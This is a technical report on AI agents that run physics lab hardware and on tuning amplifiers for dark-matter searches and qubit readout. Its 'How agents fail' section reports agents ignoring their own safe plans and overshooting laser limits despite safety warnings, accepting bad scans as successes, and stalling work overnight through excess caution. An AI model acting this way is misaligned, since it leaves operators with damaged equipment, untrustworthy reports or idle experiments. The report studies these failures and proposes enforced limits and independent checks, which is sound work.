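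Other groups divide the work among several model calls. *Large Language Model-Assisted Superconducting Qubit Experiments* (Li, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes HAL, a University of Chicago system built on Google's Gemini 3 Flash. A planner call decides what to do next, and a developer call writes the Python code for it. Language models often handle long lists of measured numbers poorly, so the planner specifies in advance a short report for the code to return, such as "Found 4 resonators". After a task succeeds, the user can save its code as an example for later tasks.

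*Automating quantum computing laboratory experiments with an agent-based AI framework* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes k-agents, a system built by a team from Oxford and Toronto. One agent splits a written procedure into stages, each with a single instruction and a rule for choosing the next stage. Other agents translate the instructions into code. An inspection agent, which has notes and example figures for each experiment, examines the new plot and reports whether the measurement worked. The agent in charge can use that report to choose the next stage without rereading the whole history.

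### Staying in the loop or leaving a program behind

An agent that stays in the loop can respond to an unforeseen fault, but it is slow. In *I gave Claude a laser*, a physicist connected Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, to a cheap laser diode, a power supply and a light meter. Asked to reach 5 milliwatts as quickly as possible, the model came within 1.3% of the target in all three runs. Each run took 14 to 23 steps and lasted 77 seconds to three minutes, or roughly 6 to 8 seconds per step.

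A language-model agent that takes six seconds per decision would be far too slow for routine tuning in a haloscope. ADMX's scripts tuned its amplifier about 28,000 to 40,000 times in the 2018 run. If an agent made ten decisions each time, the decisions alone would take 19 to 28 days. Kutlu and colleagues' look-up table takes less than two seconds per retune.

The agent can instead develop and test an ordinary program on the hardware, and the program then runs without the agent. The program is fast and responds to the same readings in the same way every time, and the people responsible for the experiment can inspect it. Anthropic reports that Claude learned to align a laser by making adjustments and watching the beam through a camera, then wrote a script that does the alignment with one command. However, a fixed program can handle only the situations its code covers.

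The two arrangements also work well together. At MIT, the lab's own software ran a loop of 200 measurements over 12 hours. The agent monitored the loop and then investigated some of the points where the measurement had failed. A haloscope experiment could divide the work the same way.

### Results on superconducting circuits

In the Chicago group's first test, the user asked HAL to find eight resonators but deliberately gave it a frequency range that contained only four. HAL scanned the range and analysed the data. After more input from the user, it ran a second scan and did the remaining analysis and fitting without help. The test doesn't show that HAL can correct a bad range on its own, because the user stepped in before the second scan.

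In the group's other demonstration, HAL reproduced a published experiment that checks whether measuring a qubit leaves it in the measured state. HAL had the article's description of the experiment and general documents about the laboratory. Li, Miller and colleagues had withheld the documentation for their ready-made routines, so HAL had to build the pulse sequences itself. A lab could use this ability to try a published tuning procedure on its own amplifier, but two demonstrations are too few to tell how often it works.

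The Oxford and Toronto agents calibrated operations on one and two qubits, then produced an entangled state of several qubits, running for hours without help. Cao and colleagues say the results matched those of expert researchers. They also tested the translation step separately, with 80 instructions drawn from eight kinds of experiment. Their agents chose the right experiment more often than a standard document-search method did, but choosing the right experiment is much easier than understanding a strange result.

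MIT's case study gives more detail on where agents need help. Four of the chip's six qubits had fixed frequencies. The agent was responsible for 40 target measurements on those four qubits, and researchers stepped in to improve four of the measurements. An experienced person can characterise a set of such qubits in about a day. Yankelevich and colleagues' impression is that agents take longer than experienced researchers even when the agents succeed, but they did not run a timed comparison. Two of the five authors work at OpenAI, which sells the model, although the MIT authors ran the experiments.

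The agent had more trouble tracing how a qubit's frequency changes with magnetic flux, the task most similar to tuning a JPA. The signal was faint over much of the range. The agent found the signal near the qubit's highest frequency, tried to improve the measurement, and stopped when it could not get a good fit. A researcher then told it to cover more flux and suggested settings. The agent's next fine scan was still poor, but it accepted the result. The researcher had to point out that the qubit's frequency had probably moved outside the scanned range at larger flux. The agent then found the missing part and traced the curve properly.

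If a tuner made this mistake with a JPA, its map of resonant frequency against flux would be wrong, and every search based on the map would start in the wrong place. The MIT group says agents have become better at reading plots as models have advanced, so this weakness may not last. Performance was already very good when the signal was clear and the qubits behaved as expected.

### QuEra's laser controller

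The Boston company QuEra builds quantum computers that control atoms with lasers. A disturbance can make one of these lasers jump to another stable frequency, where it appears locked but is useless. Returning the controls to their old values doesn't restore the original frequency. The operator has to push a coarse control well past the jump, ease it back, and check the wavelength against an absolute reference. A JPA with hysteresis poses a similar problem.

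Four specialists spent two to three weeks writing a recovery script for a laser, but it handled only the faults they had anticipated, according to a press release from QuEra (2026). The company then gave the job to Claude on a dedicated test set-up. *Model Hardware Standard*, an article by the Italian IT company noze, describes four copies of the model with separate roles. One proposed a change, one wrote it into the script, one ran the script on the laser, and one read the log and decided what to change next. They repeated this cycle hundreds of times overnight. The old script followed a fixed sequence of steps, while the new one reads the instruments first and adjusts only what the readings show is necessary.

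QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) reports the final test. The company induced seven kinds of disturbance, 100 times each, without telling the program which kind it was facing. The program recovered the correct frequency in 695 of 700 trials, or 99.3%. It took between 0.9 and 14 seconds, compared with 5 to 10 minutes for an expert. All five failures came from one problem with the test set-up, and the program correctly reported each one. The laser also jumped by itself 43 times during the project, and the program recovered it every time, though with so few cases the true failure rate could still be as high as about 7%.

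According to some accounts, Claude raised the success rate from 58% to 99.3%. QuEra's blog post and press release both give the 695 successes, and Anthropic repeats the 99.3%, but the 58% is harder to confirm because it appears in neither QuEra source. It comes from noze and from *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, an elmerdata.ai blog post drafted with help from ChatGPT. Both give it as the old script's success rate, at about 150 seconds per attempt, without the number of trials. The 700 trials tested only the new program, so the two percentages aren't comparable if the old script faced a different mix of faults.

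The accounts also differ on how long the old script took to write. elmerdata.ai reports that Anthropic's version gives "several months", while QuEra's gives two to three weeks. Both companies have an interest in a good result, since Anthropic sells Claude and QuEra wants customers to believe that its machines can run without a specialist nearby. No outside group appears to have replicated the result.

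After the recovery program, QuEra asked the agent to improve the lock by tuning twelve feedback settings that affect one another. This time the agent remained involved throughout the tuning. Over roughly 12,500 evaluations, it recomputed the whole noise spectrum after every change and reversed any change that lost the lock. The remaining frequency noise fell by a factor of five. The lock had dropped 1.6 times an hour before tuning, but afterwards it held throughout a 19-hour test.

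The team then compared the agent's settings with a specialist's manual tuning, using an instrument that had not been used in the optimisation. The two were indistinguishable over most of the spectrum. They differed at a resonance near 220 kHz, which the specialist had missed because the usual instruments don't show it. The agent's settings suppressed it about a thousandfold.

This is a good result, but the agent was compared with a person, not with an optimiser using the same score. The agent found the resonance because it scored the whole spectrum every time, and Bayesian optimisation could have used that score too. The stronger argument for the agent is how quickly it moved to a new task. When QuEra used it on a second laser wavelength, it found the settings in one unattended night, a job that normally takes weeks. Parametric amplifiers often behave differently after each cooldown, so an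 agent that could redo the set-up overnight would save a lab a lot of work.

### How agents fail

Results can vary widely between runs. In three runs of the laser-diode experiment, Claude tried to find the diode's threshold, the current at which it begins to lase. One run gave 12 mA, another gave 18 to 20 mA, and the third found no threshold. The main cause was the voltage Claude chose at the start. In the failed run, the voltage was too low for changes in the current setting to have any effect, but Claude kept raising the current setting until it had used all 50 of its steps.

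The physicist also asked for an estimate of the threshold without ever letting the diode lase. Tuning a JPA for high gain without crossing into self-oscillation is a similar task. Claude tended to do a coarse sweep first and refine it afterwards, and the coarse sweep went past the threshold. Warnings about eye safety didn't change this. In several runs Claude wrote a sensible plan with small steps and then ignored it, in one case jumping to 50 mA on the first step.

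Of 13 runs, only one truly succeeded. Its prompt gave the typical threshold range, the right voltage and a stopping point of 0.5 milliwatts, and the agent only had to find a safe lower bound. In another run, the agent also had the 0.5 milliwatt figure but still crossed the threshold three times. Newer models may well do better, but these results are a good reason not to rely on written warnings to protect the equipment in the refrigerator.

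Agents also tend to treat physical faults as software problems. At the biotechnology company Genentech, bubbles in a protein solution caused errors. Claude retried in the same well, which made more bubbles. According to noze, QuEra's agent could not diagnose hardware faults either. In a haloscope, an agent could likewise keep adjusting the pump when the fault is a damaged magnetic shield.

More knowledge may not fix this. QLab's *Can large language models (LLMs) safely run quantum experiments?* describes work at Duke and the University of Maryland in which an agent wrote control code for trapped-ion experiments. The agent needed people mainly to recognise when it was approaching a problem the wrong way, and much less to supply knowledge of the field. The MIT group likewise found that agents pursue wrong explanations for too long. Running many agents at once wouldn't help much, because the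 chip can do only one measurement at a time.

A false report of success is worse than an obvious failure because it gives people no reason to check. MIT's agent accepted a bad scan. The agent in one of the laser-diode runs measured 10 milliwatts, a clear sign of lasing, then raised the current setting to 5 A and concluded that the threshold was higher still. QuEra's recovery program avoids false reports of success by requiring one signal that shows the laser is locked and a separate one that shows the wavelength is right. An amplifier program could similarly require both the expected gain and a clean output with the test tone switched off.

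An agent can also be too cautious. QuEra's agent often stopped to ask for approval before steps it considered slightly risky, and some experiments sat idle all night. The team preferred this to an agent that wasn't cautious enough. But a haloscope collects poor data or none while it waits with an untuned amplifier.

### Limits that the agent cannot change

For an amplifier, the most important limits are on pump power and coil current. Too much pump power heats the refrigerator. Too much coil current can also produce heat, and in some devices a large change in flux leaves the amplifier in a different state. For an amplifier like ADMX's, which has run at about −2.5 mA and −1.7 dBm, a lab might set limits such as these (the numbers are invented):

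- Pump power never goes above +2 dBm.
- Coil current stays between −4 and +4 mA and changes by no more than 0.05 mA per step.
- The pump switches off if the amplifier's temperature rises above 150 mK.

The last rule has to run in local software or electronics, because an agent that takes several seconds per step would respond too late.

These limits protect the equipment, but they can't keep a JPA from oscillating, because the pump power at which oscillation starts changes with frequency and flux bias. A fixed limit low enough to prevent oscillation everywhere would rule out many good settings, so the tuner also needs to test for oscillation as it goes and lower the pump power when it finds any.

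Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard (MHS), which QuEra used, is one way to store such limits. Each device gets a driver, a piece of software that translates "read" and "write" commands into commands the device accepts. The user describes the device in plain-language tags inside the driver, or lets an agent ask questions and fill in the tags. The driver uses the tags to generate a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what the agent may adjust, and which safety limits the driver will enforce. TNW's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives the example of a heavy robot arm whose manufacturer can specify the permitted speeds and angles. A pump generator's file could list its permitted frequencies and maximum power.

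The file gives the agent the limits, but enforcing them is what protects the equipment. According to QuEra, MHS enforces bounds, interlocks and emergency stops where the software meets the hardware, regardless of the model's output. So if an agent requested +10 dBm despite the limit, the driver should reject the request. In the best published test, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University set up six faults, including a missing sample plate and an active emergency stop, and the system blocked all six before any device moved. The test was small, and none of the faults involved anything like an amplifier.

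As noze pointed out, Anthropic had not published the specification by the end of August 2026, so it is unclear whether a limit on one device can depend on the state of another. Such a rule would be useful for an amplifier because the highest sensible pump power depends on the coil current.

The Duke and Maryland system instead runs each whole script in a simulation before it reaches the hardware, comparing every operation with preset bounds. This check would suit an agent that writes its own tuning code, because it could catch a loop that raises the pump power a little too far on its last pass. A person has to approve the most sensitive actions, but the system can approve the rest automatically, which would let routine work continue overnight.

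### Recovering from a bad setting and checking a good one

Even within its limits, an agent can make the amplifier perform worse, so it needs a known safe setting to return to. Switching the pump off is the simplest option, but it leaves the receiver too noisy for much useful searching. A better fallback is the last setting that passed a full check. If the device has hysteresis, the program must also store the sequence of settings used to reach it.

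elmerdata.ai makes the point that an agent can ruin an experiment while every machine stays within its limits. In a haloscope, a small change in pump power halfway through a 100-second recording would harm nothing, but the gain would change partway through the data. The control software could prevent this by refusing all changes during a recording.

It should also log every setting, measurement and code version, with timestamps from the instruments. The agent's own account isn't enough, because it may be wrong. With this log, physicists could find out months later which recordings used a faulty setting and discard only those.

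The final check should use a measurement that the agent neither optimised nor controls, as QuEra's did. For an amplifier, that could be a noise calibration with a heated resistor, run by a separate program, along with SNR measurements at frequencies the agent didn't use for tuning. A lab could run these checks before switching to an agent's new program and at intervals afterwards.

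## How much would better tuning help dark matter searches and quantum computers?

A badly tuned amplifier can make a dark matter search several times slower. But once the gain is around 20 dB, raising it further helps only a little, and the time spent on tuning can matter more. In a quantum computer, good settings can make qubit readout faster or more accurate, and a large machine would have too many amplifiers to tune by hand.

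### How a haloscope scans

Axions near the Earth would move at slightly different speeds, which would spread their signal over about a millionth of its frequency, or 6 kHz at 6 GHz. A cavity with a quality factor of 50,000 responds to a band 120 kHz wide at that frequency. Experimenters record the noise in this band, shift the cavity's resonant frequency by a small fraction of the bandwidth, and record again. They combine the overlapping spectra and look for a narrow bump.

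Steady noise would be easy to subtract. What hides the signal is the random fluctuation that remains after averaging, which *An Haloscope Amplification Chain based on a Travelling Wave Parametric Amplifier* (2022) gives as

δP = k T_sys √(Δν/t)

where k is Boltzmann's constant, Δν is the width of the axion signal and t is the recording time. If the axion power is P and the search needs a signal-to-noise ratio of SNR, then

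t = Δν (SNR × k T_sys / P)²

With the same magnet, cavity and target sensitivity, the scan rate is proportional to 1/T_sys², where T_sys is the system noise temperature. Doubling T_sys therefore quadruples the recording time.

In a 6 GHz haloscope with no loss, a perfectly cold cavity, an ideal first amplifier and a 3 K second amplifier, the vacuum noise that arrives with the signal would contribute 0.144 K. The first amplifier would add nearly the same amount, and the second would add 3 K divided by the first one's gain.

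| Gain of first amplifier | T_sys | Scan rate compared with 20 dB |
|---|---|---|
| 10 dB | 0.57 K | 0.30 |
| 15 dB | 0.38 K | 0.70 |
| 20 dB | 0.32 K | 1 |
| 25 dB | 0.30 K | 1.14 |
| 30 dB | 0.29 K | 1.18 |

At 10 dB of gain, the scan takes about 3.3 times as long as at 20 dB. For a signal of 10⁻²³ W and a required SNR of 3.5, the recording time at each frequency would be about 13 hours instead of 4. Above 20 dB, even infinite gain would make the scan only 21% faster, and a real amplifier might lose that advantage through extra noise or drift.

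A planned detector, ADMX-EFR, gives a more realistic comparison. *Design of a Resonator Array Axion Haloscope and its Projected Sensitivity* (Dyson, Awida et al., 2026) describes the detector, which would search from 2 to 4 GHz. Boutan and seven other PNNL researchers are coauthors. In a conservative version, the JPAs have 15 dB of gain and add two photons of noise, and the system noise temperature averages 0.523 K. In an optimistic version, the JPAs have 21 dB of gain and add one photon, and the average is 0.341 K. The lower noise alone would make the scan about 2.4 times faster.

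Higher gain explains only about a third of that reduction in noise. The second amplifier has a noise temperature of at most 1.8 K, so raising the gain from 15 to 21 dB removes about 0.06 K, allowing for loss between the cavity and the JPA. Most of the rest has to come from a quieter JPA. Better settings might provide some of that reduction, but they can't remove noise inherent in the device.

### When faster tuning matters more than lower noise

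A haloscope collects no useful data while software retunes its amplifier. Lowering the system noise temperature, T_sys, by 5% cuts recording time by about 10% but leaves tuning time unchanged. Halving the tuning time saves the same amount of time if tuning takes a fifth as long as recording, and more if tuning takes longer.

In ADMX's current run, each retuning takes 75 seconds, and the software retunes every 20 kHz on average. Dyson and colleagues call the method a "naïve grid search" and expect an ordinary optimiser, such as Nelder-Mead, to be much faster. The current JPA is easier to tune than ADMX's earlier ones. Its pump is at twice the signal frequency and enters through a separate port, so changing the pump power doesn't shift the resonance. The software can therefore adjust power and flux bias separately.

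For ADMX-EFR, the team allows 32 days of retuning over three years in the conservative case and 16 days in the optimistic one. The conservative figure doesn't match the paper's description, which reduces the interval between retunings to 6.67 kHz. At that interval, covering 2 GHz would take 300,000 retunings, or 260 days at 75 seconds each. Retuning every 60 kHz would take 29 days, which is close to the team's figure, so the team may have multiplied the present 20 kHz interval by three in the calculation and divided it by three in the text.

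The difference matters a great deal for the value of a better tuner. Leaving out repeat scans, the conservative plan has about 15.6 months of recording, which gives these figures:

| Interval between retunings | Recording per interval | Tuning per interval | Noise reduction that would save as much as halving the tuning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 kHz | 1,230 s | 75 s | 1.5% |
| 6.67 kHz | 137 s | 75 s | 15% |

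Slow tuning also matters more as the rest of the detector improves. The optimistic version of ADMX-EFR would scan about ten times as fast at the same sensitivity, so recording each 60 kHz would take roughly two minutes. A 75-second tuning search would then be a serious delay.

Existing software is already much faster than that on some JPAs. *First results from the HAYSTAC axion search* reports that automatic adjustment typically took about 6 seconds after each cavity step and kept the average gain between 20.35 and 20.65 dB. Kutlu and colleagues' look-up table needed less than two seconds. An AI system would have to match these times or tune amplifiers that the simpler methods can't.

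Even if amplifier tuning were instant, the detector would still spend a lot of time not recording data. *Axion Dark Matter eXperiment: Run 1A Analysis Details* (Boutan et al., 2023) describes an earlier ADMX run in which each cycle lasted about 150 seconds and the detector recorded for about 70% of that time. Measuring the cavity took about 30 seconds. The conservative plan for ADMX-EFR sets aside nine months for cooling the detector and exchanging its tuning rods, and 166 days for moving the rods back to the frequencies of suspicious signals.

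### Why eighteen amplifiers are harder than one

ADMX-EFR would combine 18 cavities to make up for their small size. If the signals from all 18 add in phase, the signal-to-noise ratio is 18 times that of one cavity and the scan is 324 times as fast. Running 18 separate searches and combining the results afterwards would be only 18 times as fast as using one cavity.

Each cavity has its own JPA, and retuning a JPA can change the phase of its output. The software therefore has to send a common test tone through all the receivers, measure the phase differences and correct for them. If the remaining errors have a standard deviation of σ radians, the fraction of the ideal signal-to-noise ratio that survives is

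η_c = (1 + (N − 1)e^(−σ²))/N

for N cavities. With 18 cavities, an error of 15° leaves 94% of the signal-to-noise ratio and 88% of the scan rate. An error of 45° would leave only 32% of the scan rate. A tuner for such a detector can't judge each amplifier by gain and noise alone.

The 18 JPAs can be tuned at the same time, but the detector has to wait for the slowest. If each search succeeded 99% of the time, about 17% of retunings would leave at least one amplifier badly set. If one search failed, the software could repeat it, or the detector could run with the other 17 cavities at a scan rate about 11% lower.

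Joining the cavities to a single amplifier would reduce the work, but broken cavities would slow the search more. Dyson and colleagues calculate that two broken cavities would cut the scan rate to 62% with a shared amplifier and 79% with separate ones. *Probing KSVZ Axion Dark Matter near 5.9 GHz* (2025) describes another arrangement, a cavity divided into eight connected cells that share one antenna and one JPA.

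### How amplifier settings affect qubit readout

Dispersive readout determines a qubit's state from the phase of a returning microwave pulse. The receiver reduces each pulse to a number. Over many pulses, noise spreads these numbers into two bell curves, one for each state. The computer classifies each pulse as 0 or 1 by which side of a threshold its number falls on.

Kim, Dai and colleagues define the readout's signal-to-noise ratio as the distance between the centres of the two curves divided by the sum of their standard deviations. At a ratio of 3, with the threshold halfway between the centres, noise alone gives the wrong answer 0.13% of the time. The ratio grows as √(ηT), where T is the readout time and η is the measurement efficiency, the fraction of the available information that the receiver captures. A receiver with an efficiency of 0.5 therefore needs twice as long as a perfect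 one to reach the same ratio.

An experiment in *High-frequency dispersive readout of a superconducting qubit* (2025) had an efficiency of 0.45, consistent with the 0.4 to 0.6 estimated from amplifier noise and losses in the filter, circulator, cables and connectors. Better pump settings could reduce the amplifier's noise but not the losses that occur before the signal reaches it.

A longer readout gives the qubit more time to lose its energy. In Kim, Dai and colleagues' approximation, this adds an average error of about T/2T₁, where T₁ is the qubit's average lifetime. With a T₁ of 30 microseconds, a 500-nanosecond readout at a signal-to-noise ratio of 3 has a total error of about 1.0%. Suppose a poor amplifier setting doubles the noise power:

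- With the same pulse, the ratio falls to 2.1 and the total error rises to about 2.5%.
- With a pulse twice as long, the ratio returns to 3 but the total error is still about 1.8%, because the qubit has more time to decay.

A pump setting can help one qubit and hurt another. In the five-qubit experiment, changing the pump raised the slowest qubit's SNR improvement from 8.2 to 12.3 dB and cut its readout time from 1,280 to 800 nanoseconds. The same change lowered another qubit's SNR improvement from 12.9 to 6.3 dB and raised its readout time from 720 to 880 nanoseconds.

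Speed matters even more for error correction. The computer repeatedly measures about half of its qubits to detect errors, while the qubits that store the data sit idle. Designers often assume that each cycle takes one microsecond, and *Rethink the Role of Neural Decoders in Quantum Error Correction* (2026) allots 600 nanoseconds of that to the measurement pulse. Current machines can be slower. *MCMit* (2026) reports that readout on IBM's processors takes 1,560 to 2,584 nanoseconds, compared with 68 to 88 nanoseconds for a two-qubit operation.

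In *Demonstration of Logical Error Suppression in a Surface Code Memory*, Kan, Hoyt and colleagues (2026) measured how a shorter readout affects error correction. The team, mostly from PNNL, used an IBM processor where readout took up 1.94 of the 2.39 microseconds in each round. Switching to a 1.14-microsecond readout lowered the error per round by 23% in one type of memory (from 0.82% to 0.63%) and by 41% in another (from 1.67% to 0.98%). The team used a shorter readout that the processor already offered and did not adjust its amplifiers, so the result shows the benefit of saving 0.8 microseconds, but amplifier tuning might not save that much.

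A better amplifier could shorten only part of the delay. The processor in *A superconducting surface-code processor with lattice-surgery logical operations* (2026) finishes its readout within 500 nanoseconds, then waits another 300 for the photons to leave the resonators, and that wait doesn't depend on noise.

### How many amplifiers would a large machine need?

The number of amplifiers a quantum computer needs depends on its size and how many qubits share each amplifier. A common benchmark is breaking RSA-2048 encryption. Gidney's *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (2025) estimates that this would take less than a week with under a million qubits. Kawabata's *Integration and Resource Estimation of Cryoelectronics for Superconducting Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computers* (2026) uses the exact figure of 897,864 qubits and spreads them over about 90 refrigerators.

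Newer designs need fewer qubits. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) uses a different error-correcting code and needs fewer than 100,000 qubits if the calculation can take a month. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) needs about 23,000 qubits and 3.14 days, but assumes a type of qubit that never has one of the two main kinds of error.

The table assumes that every qubit needs readout. White and Naaman's group aimed for six qubits per amplifier with its JPA, and *A small footprint travelling-wave parametric amplifier with a high Signal-to-Noise Ratio improvement* (2024) gives 100 as the optimistic figure for a TWPA.

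| Design | Qubits | Amplifiers, 6 qubits each | Amplifiers, 100 qubits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney | 897,864 | 150,000 | 9,000 |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture* | 100,000 | 17,000 | 1,000 |
| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* | 23,000 | 3,800 | 230 |

If a person needed an hour to tune each amplifier, tuning 9,000 would take more than four working years. If each needed retuning once a month, one would need it about every five minutes. Ordinary software could do most of this, but if it failed on 1% of the amplifiers, someone would still have to deal with 90 cases a month. An AI agent that could diagnose those cases might be more useful than one that found slightly better settings for the rest.

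### What tuning cannot fix

Adjusting the pump and flux bias cannot make an amplifier beat the quantum limit while it amplifies both parts of the wave equally. Tuning also cannot recover signal lost on the way to the amplifier. Dyson and colleagues expect 1.5 dB of loss between the cavity and the JPA, which removes 29% of the signal and roughly doubles the recording time.

The cavity also emits noise, which no amplifier setting would reduce. In *Maximizing Quantum Enhancement in Axion Dark Matter Experiments*, Kuo, Bartram and colleagues (2024) put the temperature of ADMX's cavity photons at about 0.3 K, around half of the 0.59 K average system noise in the search from 1.1 to 1.3 GHz.

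Braggio, Balembois and colleagues estimate in *Quantum-enhanced sensing of axion dark matter* (2024) that scanning for axions from 1 to 10 GHz at a useful sensitivity would take hundreds of years with amplifiers of this kind, even with the best superconducting magnets and cavities. A 20% improvement from tuning would still leave the scan too long to complete.

### Squeezing and photon counting

Squeezing reduces the noise in one part of the wave and increases it in the other. A haloscope can use one parametric amplifier to squeeze the noise that travels towards the cavity and reflects off it. A second amplifies only the quieter part. The experimenters can then connect the cavity more strongly to the receiver, so each recording covers a wider band. HAYSTAC doubled its scan rate this way in a real search. Loss, especially in the circulator, replaces some of the squeezed noise with ordinary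 noise. Kuo and colleagues say this often limits the improvement to about a factor of two.

In *Accelerated Weak Signal Search Using Mode Entanglement and State Swapping*, Jiang, Ruddy and colleagues (2023) got a larger improvement by amplifying the signal before it reached those lossy components. They used two pumps on a circuit with two resonances. One pump swapped signals between the resonances, and the other amplified the signals and linked their noise. In a mock search, they injected a fake axion signal with about 1% of the strength of vacuum noise and moved it past the resonance in 10 kHz steps.

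The signal-to-noise ratio was 2.36 times that of a quantum-limited search with the same recording time, which makes the search 5.6 times as fast. A slight imbalance between the pumps could raise the speedup to about eight times. The experiment had no magnet or axion cavity, so it avoided some of the hardest parts of a real search. The setup needed more tuning than an ordinary JPA, because the two pumps had to be balanced and kept in phase with a separate amplifier.

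A photon counter avoids the amplifier's half photon of noise. An empty cavity has uncertain wave amplitudes but exactly zero photons, so a perfect counter would register nothing until a photon arrived. In Braggio and colleagues' detector, an arriving photon and a pump together excite a qubit, which the receiver then reads out. The cycle takes about 17 microseconds.

They used it in an actual axion search at 7.37 GHz, in a 2-tesla magnet. Compared with a quantum-limited amplifier, the speed-up is

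R = η²Δν/Γ

where η is now the fraction of photons detected, Δν is the width of the axion signal and Γ is the rate of false counts. With η = 0.46, Δν = 7.3 kHz and Γ = 85 per second, R is about 18, which the team rounds to 20. This is a calculated comparison, since the team did not repeat the search with an amplifier. The search covered only about 0.4 MHz.

Kuo and colleagues favour counters above about 5 GHz, provided that the cavity is cold and that the counter either tunes over a wide range or has very few false counts. The cavity needs to be cold because a counter also detects thermal photons. At 5 GHz, a cavity contains an average of 0.43 thermal photons at 0.2 K, but only 0.008 at 0.05 K. With a 0.2 K cavity, the counter outperforms an ordinary amplifier above about 9 GHz and a squeezed one above about 11 GHz. *Analysis of single-photon and linear amplifier detectors* (Lamoreaux, van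 Bibber and colleagues, 2013) had put the crossover at around 10 GHz.

The main practical obstacle to using counters is their narrow tuning range. Kuo and colleagues say a counter should be tunable over at least 20% of its frequency to follow a typical cavity, while present ones cover less than 3%. Counters also need tuning. Braggio and colleagues' detector had a flux bias and a pump, and its efficiency varied by about 10% over minutes, mainly because the flux drifted slowly and the qubit's lifetime changed. For ADMX-EFR's range of 2 to 4 GHz, parametric amplifiers are still more practical.
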